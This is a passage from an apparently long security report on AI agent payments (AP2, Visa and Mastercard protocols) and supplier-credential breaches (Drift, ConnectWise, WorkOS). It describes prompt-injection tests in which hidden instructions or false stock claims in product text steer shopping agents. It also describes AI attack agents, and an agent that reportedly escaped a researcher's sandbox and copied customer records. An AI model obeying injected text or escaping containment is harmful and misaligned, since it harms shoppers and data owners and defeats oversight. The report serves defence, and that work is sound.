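5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the mandates, and its payment processor checks the payment before it goes through.

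| Signed document | Signer | Who checks it | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Shop | Shop | The basket still matches the offer |
| Checkout mandates | User (open), agent (closed) | Shop | Item, quantity and seller |
| Payment mandates | User (open), agent (closed) | Wallet provider, payment processor and, where relevant, card network | Amount, payee and link to the basket |
| Receipts | Shop and payment processor | Whoever examines a dispute | Each receipt matches its mandate |

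In simplified form, the wallet provider and the processor approve the payment only if

amount ≤ $200, payee = the named shop, and the payment's hash = the offer's hash.

A charge of $199 passes, but if the shop adds $5 for delivery, the total of $204 fails. The agent can't raise the limit because it can't sign for the user. The shop or the wallet provider can bring the user back to approve the new total.

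The wallet provider sees the amount and the payee but may not see the basket. This protects the user's privacy but leaves the shop as the only party that has to check the item. If a dishonest shop persuades the agent to accept a different shoe at the same price, nobody else may notice until someone compares the two mandates in a dispute.

A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's private key. But an agent that has followed an injected instruction could sign two $199 purchases under one $200 mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to sign again until a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. It permits the wallet provider, card network and payment processor to reject the second purchase but doesn't require them to. Since AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, a wallet provider would be wise to reject the second purchase by default. The agent's developer can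 also put the signing key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing.

For repeated purchases, a mandate can limit how often the agent pays and how much it spends in total. If the budget is B and the agent has already made payments a₁ to aₙ₋₁, a new payment aₙ passes only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B.

For example, a clinic could allow up to twelve monthly payments of at most $100 each, with a total budget of $1,000. If each payment were $100, the eleventh would exceed the budget and fail. Whoever enforces the budget has to keep a running total and, like Muruaga's gateway, handle requests one at a time.

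### Signed web requests

AP2 limits what an agent can do but leaves the shop to decide which agents to deal with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay help the shop decide. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its request to the shop, and the shop verifies the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, also checks the agent against Visa's registry of approved agents.

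An attacker could copy a signed request and send it again (a replay), so a valid signature alone isn't enough. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how the company, which handles web traffic for other companies, checks for replays. Each request carries a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once. Cloudflare rejects the request if it has expired or its nonce has appeared recently. It also checks a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and then verifies the signature.

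Suppose an agent signs a request at 10:00 that expires at 10:05. The shop rejects a copy sent at 10:06 because the request has expired, and one sent at 10:02 because the nonce is already on its list of used nonces. An attacker who changes the nonce invalidates the signature. The shop must keep each nonce on the list until the request expires, and all its servers must share the list. Otherwise, a server that had not received the original would accept the copy. At 200 signed requests a second, a five-minute list holds 60,000 nonces, which is easy to store.

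The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. If it leaves out the amount, someone who intercepts the request could change the amount without invalidating the signature. Visa's protocol therefore has further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment. Replay protection doesn't catch an agent that retries after a lost reply, because the new request has a new nonce. The shop needs an order number to recognise the repeat, just as the billing API needs a task number for refunds.

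### What each protocol proves

According to Cloudflare, Mastercard Agent Pay checks signed requests in a similar way. Mastercard also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a standard for recording what the user authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that this record supports a later dispute but doesn't prevent the payment.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol relies more on the company that runs the agent. In the first version, from September 2025, the shopper confirms a purchase in an application such as ChatGPT. A payment company issues a token that is valid for one merchant, up to a maximum amount, and until a set time.

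| Protocol | About the agent | About the user | About the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | It holds the key named in the open mandate | The user, or the agent's provider on her behalf, signed the mandate | The exact charge, and any limit she set |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | It is on Visa's registry | Whether she has an account with the shop | Optional payment information, with its own signature |
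| Mastercard Agent Pay, with Verifiable Intent | It signed the request | A record of what she authorised | What that record contains |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The request came from a platform the shop knows | The platform's word that she confirmed | A maximum for one merchant |

A shop could combine these protections, using Visa's registry to decide whether to admit an agent and AP2's mandates to decide whether to accept its order. But an approved agent with a valid mandate can still choose the wrong product, and researchers have tested how easily a merchant can cause this.

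### Prompt-injection tests of AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping system on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. Without an attack, it never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten runs. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten runs, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's wishes. In a separate test, a malicious shopper tried to get other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 6% to 51%.

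Louck and colleagues tested the sample shopping agent from version 0.2. In their tests the shopper was honest, and the malicious text came from a merchant's product descriptions.

| What the attack changed | Kind of text | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| What the signed basket contained | Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
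| Which product the agent chose | False factual claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The researchers improved the wording of the instructions over three rounds. In the first round, the lookup attack worked in 32% of runs and the basket attack in 14%, so the rates in the table apply to an attacker who keeps refining the instructions. The models are small and cheap, but they belong to Google's Flash-Lite line, which AP2's sample agents use by default.

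The lookup attack lets one customer see another's payment methods. The agent looked up payment methods by email address, and the wallet returned them for any address the agent supplied. The reply contained a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242" rather than a full card number. This is the same design fault as letting the model fill in the clinic number, and it has the same remedy. The wallet should take the customer's identity from the login session. Spending limits don't prevent the attack, because the lookup happens before there is a mandate. The protocol's vendor accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity, but the attack still worked when the researchers wrote their paper.

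The attack on product choice relies on a claim in the merchant's text rather than an instruction that the agent could refuse. For example, the text might include a claim that the cheaper product is no longer available and that a more expensive one has replaced it. Louck and colleagues tried this on 17 Google models, and it worked in 23.3% to 73.3% of runs, depending on the model. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 but 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which declined to recommend the product, checked with the merchant or suggested a third product.

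AP2 isn't the cause of this weakness. In two unrelated agent frameworks, the same kind of claim changed the agent's choice in 59 of 60 runs, while the choice never changed in 60 runs without the claim. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the strongest versions in all 12 runs when it read them on a web page. A company that tests its agent only by typing attacks into the chat could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

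In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available. The published attack rates come from test systems and sample code, so they don't show how often fraud occurs in real agent payments.

### Forged payments and unwanted payments

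A payment is forged if somebody creates or alters it without the user's authority. For example, if a thief changed a charge from $199 to $1,990, the signature would no longer match and the wallet provider would refuse the payment.

A payment with valid signatures can also be one the user didn't want. Suppose she asks for running shoes and sets a $200 limit. A suitable pair costs $120, but a false claim that it has sold out leads the agent to buy a $199 pair. The shop is genuine, the price matches the offer and the charge is within her limit, so every check passes. If her mandate had listed only the $120 pair, the shop's check would have failed, but a user who names the exact product loses much of the benefit of having an agent shop around.

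Limits stop some unwanted payments. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's payee and amount limits to the results of successful attacks on 27 models. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 payments that an attacker had redirected. An amount limit set at the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated charges but none of the 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. A tight amount limit also stopped all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a generous budget would have let them through.

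AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they rely on such limits to keep the damage small. Louck and colleagues object that the limits are optional. The sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none, and the software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The user does see the final basket and could catch an error, but the tests involved no people, so the attack rates don't measure how many shoppers would have noticed.

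Louck and colleagues propose comparing the signed basket with what the user saw, which would catch the unrequested extras. The comparison can't catch a false claim about stock, because the basket matches the listing, and it rejected none of 68 such cases. For these, they propose asking the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68. It also required confirmation for all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had stated no budget, but for none of the eight where the user had stated one.

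The rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. With a $200 budget, it would probably allow the switch from the $120 pair to the $199 pair without confirmation. A user who wants protection from that switch needs a second, lower threshold for confirmation.

### Limits and checks across accounts

The booking company also needs limits on the payments its own agent makes. The simplest limit on refunds is to send them only to the card that paid the invoice. The agent then doesn't choose the payee, so an injected instruction can't redirect the refund.

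For other payments, the company can combine several limits, because each misses something.

| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $200 | Several payments of $199 |
| Per payee and clinic | Only accounts the clinic has approved | Overpayments to an approved account |
| Per clinic and day | $300 | Small losses at many clinics |
| Whole company and day | $5,000 | Losses that stay below the total |

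The company-wide limit matters because a single fault can affect every clinic. With only the $300 daily limit per clinic, the agent could still pay out $150,000 across 500 clinics in a day.

Some fraud is visible only when the company compares accounts. If an attacker gets the agent to pay $90 from each of 40 clinics to the same bank account, the attacker collects $3,600, and no clinic's payment looks unusual. The company can count how many clinics pay each payee:

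n(p) = number of different clinics that paid payee p in the past 24 hours.

The company could raise an alert when n(p) reaches three for a payee new to the service. A well-known supplier may receive money from hundreds of clinics a day, so for established payees the company should compare n(p) with its past values. If the company also holds first payments to new payees for a day, the alert comes before any of the $3,600 is sent.

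The same count works for cards. A card used on two clinics' accounts may belong to a bookkeeper who works for both, but use on 20 accounts suggests that the card is stolen. The company can compare keyed hashes of the card numbers so that staff who review alerts never see the numbers. A payment processor or card network can run this check across many companies, and may notice a payee that each company has seen only once.

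A person should approve payments based on the running total as well as the amount of each payment. With a threshold of $200 per payee per day, a second payment of $199 to the same payee on the same day needs approval. The company should also require approval for any new payee and, as with new administrators, ask for it outside the conversation.

### Legitimate agents and fraud models

Many fraud checks test whether a customer behaves like a person. They may use mouse movements, time spent on a page, the device, and whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. A legitimate agent can fail all of these checks. It may run in a data centre, share its network address with thousands of other customers' agents, and go from search to payment in seconds.

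Suppose a shop receives 10,000 payments a day from people, and its fraud model flags 100 of them, of which 50 are fraudulent. If the shop starts receiving 2,000 legitimate agent payments a day and the model flags them all, it has 2,100 alerts but still only 50 frauds, so the share of alerts that are fraudulent falls from 50% to 2.4%. The staff can't review them all, and if the shop blocks every flagged payment, it rejects all 2,000 legitimate agent payments.

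A shop can't exempt agents from fraud checks, because fraudsters would then pretend to be agents. Signed requests let the shop identify agents it trusts and compare each agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. The shop should still check these agents' payments, because a manipulated agent's requests also carry a valid signature.

AP2 also lets the payment message include a flag for the card issuer that an agent was involved, and lets the payment mandate include risk data collected on the approval screen. A fraud model could then assess the device on which the user approved the mandate instead of the server from which the agent paid. This helps most when the user is present, because data from an open mandate approved last week is little evidence of whether someone has since manipulated the agent.

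### Who bears the loss

AP2 is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use to set their own liability rules. It does not set rules for who pays when something goes wrong, and its documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable. The specification covers how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves to others the dispute procedure and how long the parties must keep the records.

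That evidence can show which party failed to make a required check when a payment is forged. If the payment was authorized but unwanted, the evidence may count against the user, because it proves she approved the limit and the agent stayed within it. The mandates don't preserve the product description that misled the agent. Whoever runs the agent should therefore keep a copy of the text it read before choosing, or the user may have no way to show that the merchant made a false claim.

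If the booking company can negotiate its own contracts, it could assign each loss to the party responsible for the check that failed. The wallet provider would bear the loss if it released money above the signed limit, the shop if it accepted an item that the mandate excluded, and the agent's operator if the agent signed two purchases under a mandate for one. The merchant could be liable for a false product description. If the agent misjudges what the clinic wanted but stays within every limit, no party has failed a check, so the contract has to state who pays.

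## Salesloft Drift in 2025 and ConnectWise in 2026: one supplier's access to many customers

A payment mandate expires after the purchase it covers, but many suppliers need standing access to their customers' systems, so they hold working credentials for all those customers at once. Businesses connected Drift, an AI sales chat agent from the software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and each connection gave Drift an OAuth token.

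*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from these businesses' Salesforce accounts. The Google researchers believe the main aim was to search the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Those passwords and keys would still work after Drift's tokens were cancelled, so the researchers told affected customers to search their own records for them and replace any they found.

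Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Neither is a count of confirmed thefts. One token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the store that held the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift, so the theft could reach hundreds of companies. The intruder worked through the organisations with an ordinary Python script, and no AI agent had to make decisions. The danger would have been the same if Drift had been a conventional program with the same store.

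Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the attacks stopped. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens too. After an intruder gains access to a store of tokens, the supplier should revoke all of them, including those with no known misuse.

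### Attempted sign-ins at 2,250 ConnectWise customers

ConnectWise sells software to IT firms that manage computers for small and medium-sized companies. Its Cloud Backup service copies a company's email and files from Microsoft 365. An administrator at each company approves the backup application once, and from then on it can read and write the company's data without anyone logging in.

In October 2026 attackers used a stolen credential that belonged to the application itself. The security firm Huntress found that the credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Multi-factor authentication gave no protection because no person was signing in. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state,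 and ConnectWise agreed. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

The figure of more than 2,250 tenants counts attempted sign-ins, although reports disagree on whether the attackers got in. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as writing that the group used ARTEX, a framework of AI agents, "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". CyberScoop had quoted Microsoft as saying "to reach". The FBI's alert of 13 November also describes attempted sign-ins, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) and The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), but The Vanguard USA (2026) paraphrased the alert as saying that the attack gave access.

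| Number of tenants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Attempted sign-ins, according to Microsoft |
| Nearly 1,000 | Sign-in activity from the attackers' address, found by Huntress |
| More than 300 | Successful sign-ins among those 1,000 |
| 162 | Unauthorised sign-ins that Huntress had confirmed by 16 October |

Microsoft did not say how many tenants the attackers entered, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that they took data. Huntress saw a separate wave of attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade. Most of them did not use ConnectWise, so the application had no access there and the attempts failed, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

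Microsoft's summary links the 2,250 tenants to a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute, but its detailed findings connect that rate to password guessing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the guessing peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute against 327 accounts at eight organisations, and produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. With the stolen application credentials, the attackers made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or a little over 50 a minute. Trying 2,250 tenants would have taken 47 seconds at the first rate and 45 minutes at 50 a minute. An alarm set for thousands of attempts a minute would have detected the password guessing but missed the successful sign-ins.

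### What the ARTEX agents added

A developer published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps towards it, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to models from outside providers.

Fast sign-ins alone are weak evidence that agents contributed much, because the Drift thief automated the same kind of work with a script. Huntress saw the ConnectWise sign-ins move through customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which also suggests a script with a list of targets. An agent can save more time between steps, because it reads the result of one attempt and chooses the next without waiting for a person. Several agents can also follow different routes at once, day and night.

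Microsoft reported that in several cases Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Other attackers using ARTEX were faster. In one case, an agent stole data five minutes after it started searching public code for leaked credentials. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against many targets.

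There is less evidence that the agents adapted. Microsoft credits ARTEX with speeding up reconnaissance, password guessing and the misuse of applications, but the published accounts do not separate the agents' choices from those of the people directing them. In a different ARTEX campaign, the security company CrowdStrike found that a person directed the agents at key points. Huntress described the activity inside two compromised ConnectWise customers as "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate", according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. The application made itself an administrator and then added new credentials to a few other applications, which varied somewhat. The agents probably helped the group try more routes in less time, but the stolen credential determined how many customers a successful sign-in could reach.

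### A token for one hour and a token for 90 days

Suppose the booking company's agent also enters invoices in the accounting software of its 500 clinics. The company then holds tokens for all 500 clinics, as Drift did for its customers, and has to decide how long each token should last.

| | One-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left when a thief takes it | 30 minutes | 45 days |
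| Records a thief could copy over the full term, at ten a minute | 600 | 1,296,000 |
| Renewals for each clinic over 90 days | 2,160 | 1 |
| If the login server fails for two hours | The agent has to stop | The agent can usually continue |

The averages are based on the assumption that theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life. The shorter token increases dependence on the login server, but renewing 500 tokens an hour takes only about eight requests a minute.

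How long a thief can use stolen credentials is, in simplified form,

exposure = min(time until revocation, time until the last stolen credential expires).

In the Drift case, tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known theft. A 90-day token issued and stolen on 8 August would have worked for those 12 days, and until 6 November if no one had revoked it. A one-hour token would have expired the same day.

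The formula refers to the last stolen credential because services often issue tokens in pairs. The access token gives access to the data and soon expires, while the refresh token lasts longer and lets its holder obtain new access tokens. Salesloft had to revoke both kinds. Limiting access tokens to one hour gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. In an unrelated case, Microsoft observed a group that kept stolen sessions active by signing in about every 30 minutes until defenders revoked them. When the group did not maintain its access, the tokens stopped working after about 30 days.

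The booking company can limit this by making each refresh token valid for one use. The login server replaces the token at every renewal and keeps a record of the old one. If the thief renews first, the company's own agent will later present the used token, and the server can cancel both parties' access and raise an alert. The server would detect the theft within about an hour if the clinic's agent renews hourly. But if a clinic is dormant, no agent would present the old token and the thief could keep renewing, so the company should cancel connections it no longer uses.

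At ConnectWise, the attackers held the application's own credential and could use it to request a new token in each tenant, so shorter token lifetimes would not have stopped them. A company also has to replace such credentials regularly, and many don't. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked credentials, found that about 64% of the valid ones it had discovered in public code in 2022 still worked four years later, according to Help Net Security.

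Even an hour gives an automated attack plenty of time. At 50 sign-ins a minute, a thief could enter all 500 clinics in ten minutes. A short lifetime stops the thief from returning the next day and limits how much data they can take from each clinic, but it does little to reduce the number of clinics they can enter.

### Binding a token to the client that received it

The booking company can use the stricter kind of token described earlier, which works only with a matching private key. Its agent creates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the login server, which puts a hash of that key into the token. On every call, the agent signs a short message containing the time and the operation with its private key, and the accounting API checks the signature against the hash in the token. A thief who copied only the token can't produce the signature. If the thief also copies a signed message,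 it soon expires and can't be used for a different operation.

Binding tokens to a private key would stop a thief from using copied tokens on another computer, as long as the key isn't stored with them. The company can keep the key in a hardware module or a key service that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the agent's server could still request signatures, but would have to make the calls through that server, where the company can see them and cut them off. Binding might therefore have prevented much of the Drift theft, though the public accounts do not establish whether the intruder could also have made the calls from Drift's own systems.

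Refresh tokens and application credentials should also be bound to a key. If only the access token is bound, a thief who has the refresh token can register a new key and receive a valid access token for it.

### Restricting where calls come from

ConnectWise's backup application normally signed in from Microsoft's cloud, but the attackers signed in from an address at a commercial hosting provider. A rule that accepted the application only from ConnectWise's own addresses would have blocked those sign-ins, even with a genuine credential. Such a rule is easier to apply to a backup service, which usually runs in a few known places, than to an employee, who may travel.

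A rule that allows a supplier to connect only from certain addresses has to be narrow. In the Drift case, Larsen and colleagues list one address at Amazon's cloud service among those linked to the thief, along with many from Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A customer that had allowed all of Amazon's cloud because a supplier ran there would also have allowed the thief's address there. Blocking known hostile addresses is even weaker protection, since Microsoft and GitGuardian warn that attackers' agents keep changing the traces defenders might use to recognise them.

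The supplier needs fixed outgoing IP addresses and has to announce changes in advance, or its customers will block its legitimate calls. An intruder working from inside the supplier's network also passes the address check. Network restrictions and token binding fail in different situations, so it makes sense to use both. For example, if a thief copies a private key that the company stored carelessly, token binding no longer protects the accounting API, but the network restriction still blocks calls from the thief's own computer.

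### Separate keys and separate stores

The ConnectWise application had one credential that worked in every tenant that had consented to the application. As with the Slack secrets, the booking company should have a separate key for each clinic, which also lets it cancel one key without interrupting the other 499 clinics. On some platforms, each clinic can register its own application and give the company a key that works only for that clinic.

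Drift already had separate tokens for its customers, but one token could open the store that held them all. Separate keys help only if a thief can't take them all at once. The part of the booking company's system that works for clinic 112 should be able to fetch only that clinic's key, and only by presenting a signed task that names the clinic. No account used in daily work should be able to read the whole store. Staff may need that access after a disaster, and two people should then have to approve it.

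The store is also a good place to detect theft, because a thief has to fetch each key from it. If the agent normally fetches 20 clinics' keys in an hour and one process fetches 60 in a minute, the store should refuse further requests. This limit works even if the thief plans to use the keys slowly and from many addresses.

The FBI recommends giving applications only the permissions they need. This can't do much to restrict what a backup service reads, because the service has to read almost everything, but it needs to write only when it restores something. A customer could grant write permission for a particular restoration and withdraw it afterwards. Neither a backup service nor the booking company's invoice agent needs permission to make itself an administrator.

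### Stopping tasks and sub-agents

Revoking a token often cuts off less access than people expect. Suppose someone with a stolen login gets the booking company's agent to export clinic 112's accounts at 10:00. The agent divides the work among three sub-agents, each with its own token that lasts until 10:30. At 10:05 the company revokes the original agent's token. If the accounting API checks only each token's signature and expiry time, the sub-agents can keep reading until 10:30, or longer if they can renew their tokens.

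To prevent this, every token should carry the number of the task from which it came. If R is the list of cancelled tasks, the API accepts a token t only if

t has not expired, and task(t) ∉ R.

Cancelling the task then disables the first token and all three sub-agents' tokens together. The login server also has to refuse renewals for any task on the cancellation list, and the list must reach the API quickly. If the login server sends it every 30 seconds, an intruder signing in to 50 clinics a minute could enter 25 more before the cancellation takes effect. The API can instead look up the current list on each call, but it then depends on a central system. Ibrahim and Li's design for delegation involves the same trade-off.

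Some jobs keep running without another token check. The accounting software, for example, may accept an export request at 10:01 and spend an hour preparing the file. The company has to cancel running and queued jobs by task number, close open connections, and delete finished files before anyone downloads them. It should also tell the software that runs the sub-agents to stop them, but an outside operator may ignore the message, so the API has to block the sub-agents' requests whether or not they are stopped.

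An intruder may also have created new ways in. At one ConnectWise customer, a ConnectWise application made itself an administrator and, within about five minutes, added credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them belonging to Huntress. Those credentials were valid until 2028 and would have kept working after ConnectWise's own applications were shut down. Huntress found and removed the one on its application. ConnectWise told customers that disabling its connections prevents new connections but does not undo earlier changes. Revoking access therefore has to include searching for every account, role and credential that the stolen identity created after the theft, and for anything those accounts then created.

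Huntress saw the attackers sweep through customers between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October. ConnectWise shut off access to Cloud Backup at 05:00 on 17 October, more than 44 hours after the sweep ended. About eight hours later, it also took its monitoring and user-management services offline.

Customers could not restore lost data while the service was offline. ConnectWise's *Cloud Backup (formerly known as SkyKick) Service Interruption* (2026) still carried restoration updates on 19 November, and the IT firms had to fetch replacement keys and install them in each affected integration. A company has less reason to hesitate before cutting off access if it can cancel one customer's key, one task or one type of action. It should also practise replacing all its keys, so that it knows how long customers will be without the service.

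### What customers, ConnectWise and Microsoft could see

ConnectWise customers could check their own records for new roles or credentials, and for sign-ins by the backup application from an unfamiliar address. Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* reports that ConnectWise also told customers to look for unauthorised mail-forwarding rules. In the Drift case, the intruder deleted the query jobs that had extracted the data, but the logs remained, so customers could review what Drift's account had done. They had to ask Salesforce for the exact queries.

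No single party had the whole picture of the ConnectWise attack.

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The application's sign-ins and changes in its own tenant | The same sign-ins at other customers |
| ConnectWise | Its own systems and planned work | What happened inside customers' tenants |
| Huntress | The pattern across the customers it monitored | Other tenants, and whether ConnectWise had planned an action |
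| Microsoft | Sign-ins across tenants, including organisations that did not use ConnectWise | ConnectWise's plans, unless ConnectWise shared them |

Huntress saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles at roughly 50 organisations. It thought this was probably ConnectWise's own automation, because the software signature matched, but ConnectWise had not confirmed it. A monitoring firm or platform can see unusual activity across many customers, but only the supplier can confirm whether it ordered the change. If suppliers published a signed list of planned changes, customers and monitoring firms could check such events within minutes.

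For one customer, a new network address is weak evidence of an attack, because the supplier may have moved a server. Reading thousands of emails is also normal for a backup service. But if 162 customers see the same unexpected address within two hours, an attack or a change at the supplier is much more likely than coincidence. Failed sign-ins at organisations that never used the supplier are even stronger evidence of an attack, since a backup service has no reason to sign in to a tenant it doesn't back up.

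The operator of the accounting software could therefore count, for each supplier,

m = number of different clinics the supplier's application entered from a new address in the past hour.

If innocent causes give each clinic a 1% chance of such an event on any day, and the events are independent, 500 clinics produce an average of five a day, or about one every five hours. Twenty in an hour would justify suspending the application's access from new addresses. The count combines all new addresses because an attacker could evade a per-address count by using a different address for each clinic. But when the supplier moves a server, all 500 clinics may see a new address at once, which is another reason to announce such changes. An attacker who enters only two clinics a day would stay below the threshold.

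Microsoft and GitGuardian also advise companies to look for the reverse pattern, a single source that signs in as several applications. The ConnectWise attackers used four application credentials and signed in from the same address range they had used for failed password guessing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft could make that connection, but a customer who saw only the backup application's sign-in could not.

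The booking company can add decoys, as with its marker records. It sets up five invented clinics in the accounting software and puts their keys in the store. Its agent never uses these keys, so any use indicates a theft or a serious fault. If a thief works through all 505 clinics and the decoys are at random places in the list, the first decoy comes on average at position 506/6, or about 84. At 50 sign-ins a minute, the alert arrives in under two minutes. If the alert automatically suspends the company's access, the thief reaches about 83 real clinics instead of 500. If somebody has to read the alert first and takes ten minutes, the thief will already have reached all 500.

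Contracts should specify who shares these alerts, since the accounting firm, the booking company and the clinics are separate organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "federated governance" for organisations that run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, where none can control the whole system alone. For the booking company, the rules could require each party to report suspicious use of a supplier's credentials within 15 minutes and let the accounting firm suspend the supplier without asking every clinic. The parties can find the pattern by exchanging only the application's name, the time, the network address and the type of action, without showing one another any clinic's accounts.

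## WorkOS in 2026: missing rate limits and late detection

WorkOS sells login and access-control software to other software companies. Its sales staff looked up customers in an internal tool that combined data from its sales, support and messaging systems. In October 2026 an outside researcher's AI agent got into the tool through its API and copied records in bulk. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives the dates.

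| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October | First confirmed unauthorised access to the tool's API |
| 30 October | The agent retrieves records in bulk. After it has finished, an employee notices unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS takes the tool off the public internet |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS secures the tool's login, revokes or replaces credentials for connected services, and restricts access to its other internal tools |
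| 2 November | WorkOS publishes its first notice and starts to notify customers |
| 3–5 November | The researcher contacts WorkOS and provides evidence |

The records included business contacts, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. A limited number of support messages contained email addresses of the customers' own users.

The API exposed records about many customers and did not limit how fast a caller could read them. The agent belonged to a stranger, but a company's own agent could do similar damage through such an API if an attacker directed it with an injected instruction or a stolen token.

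### Four failings

WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection:

1. The API was reachable from the internet, although only staff should have been able to use it.
2. It accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers, and WorkOS's controls had not kept that credential out of the live system.
3. It had no rate limit.
4. Monitoring did not detect the activity soon enough.

The tool ran on an old platform. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools, but not this one, to a newer platform with stronger controls.

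According to WorkOS, controls in these four areas would have "mitigated or prevented entirely" the incident. Closing the API to the internet or rejecting the weak credential could have kept the agent out. A rate limit and better monitoring could only have reduced the loss, but they would also limit the damage from an intruder with a valid credential, as in the Drift and ConnectWise cases.

### What WorkOS could verify

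The researcher gave WorkOS request details, timestamps and traces the agent had left. WorkOS's security team and an independent forensics firm matched these to the company's logs, which is good evidence that the researcher's agent was responsible. The firm also validated WorkOS's finding that the incident affected only sales and support data. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) had given this as the company's current analysis on 2 November, while the investigation was still under way.

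Other parts of the account rely on the researcher, who told WorkOS that the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment while running security benchmarks with ARTEX, the framework used in the ConnectWise attack, and that its contact with WorkOS was unintended. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the researcher has publicly explained how the agent escaped.

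The researcher also told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. WorkOS writes that the researcher "confirmed" this, but a company can't tell from its own logs what happened to a copy on someone else's computer. Affected customers should therefore treat the data as exposed. Bot Mutiny adds that WorkOS did not say how many customers were affected.

Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure, also took five days to detect an intruder that month. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the attacker entered a test system on 26 October and reached parts of the live system on 29 October. Chainstack detected the attacker and cut off access on 31 October.

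Faster detection is possible. Agents run by the startup Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's business systems within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By then the agents had reached salary information and Slack messages, so limits on what a caller can read are useful even where monitoring works.

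### The token-bucket limit

A common way to limit requests is the token bucket. Its tokens are just counters and have nothing to do with access tokens. Each caller has a bucket that starts full with b tokens, and every request uses one. The system adds r tokens a second but never lets the bucket hold more than b. If the bucket is empty, the API refuses the request and tells the caller when to try again. In t seconds, a caller can therefore make at most

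b + rt requests.

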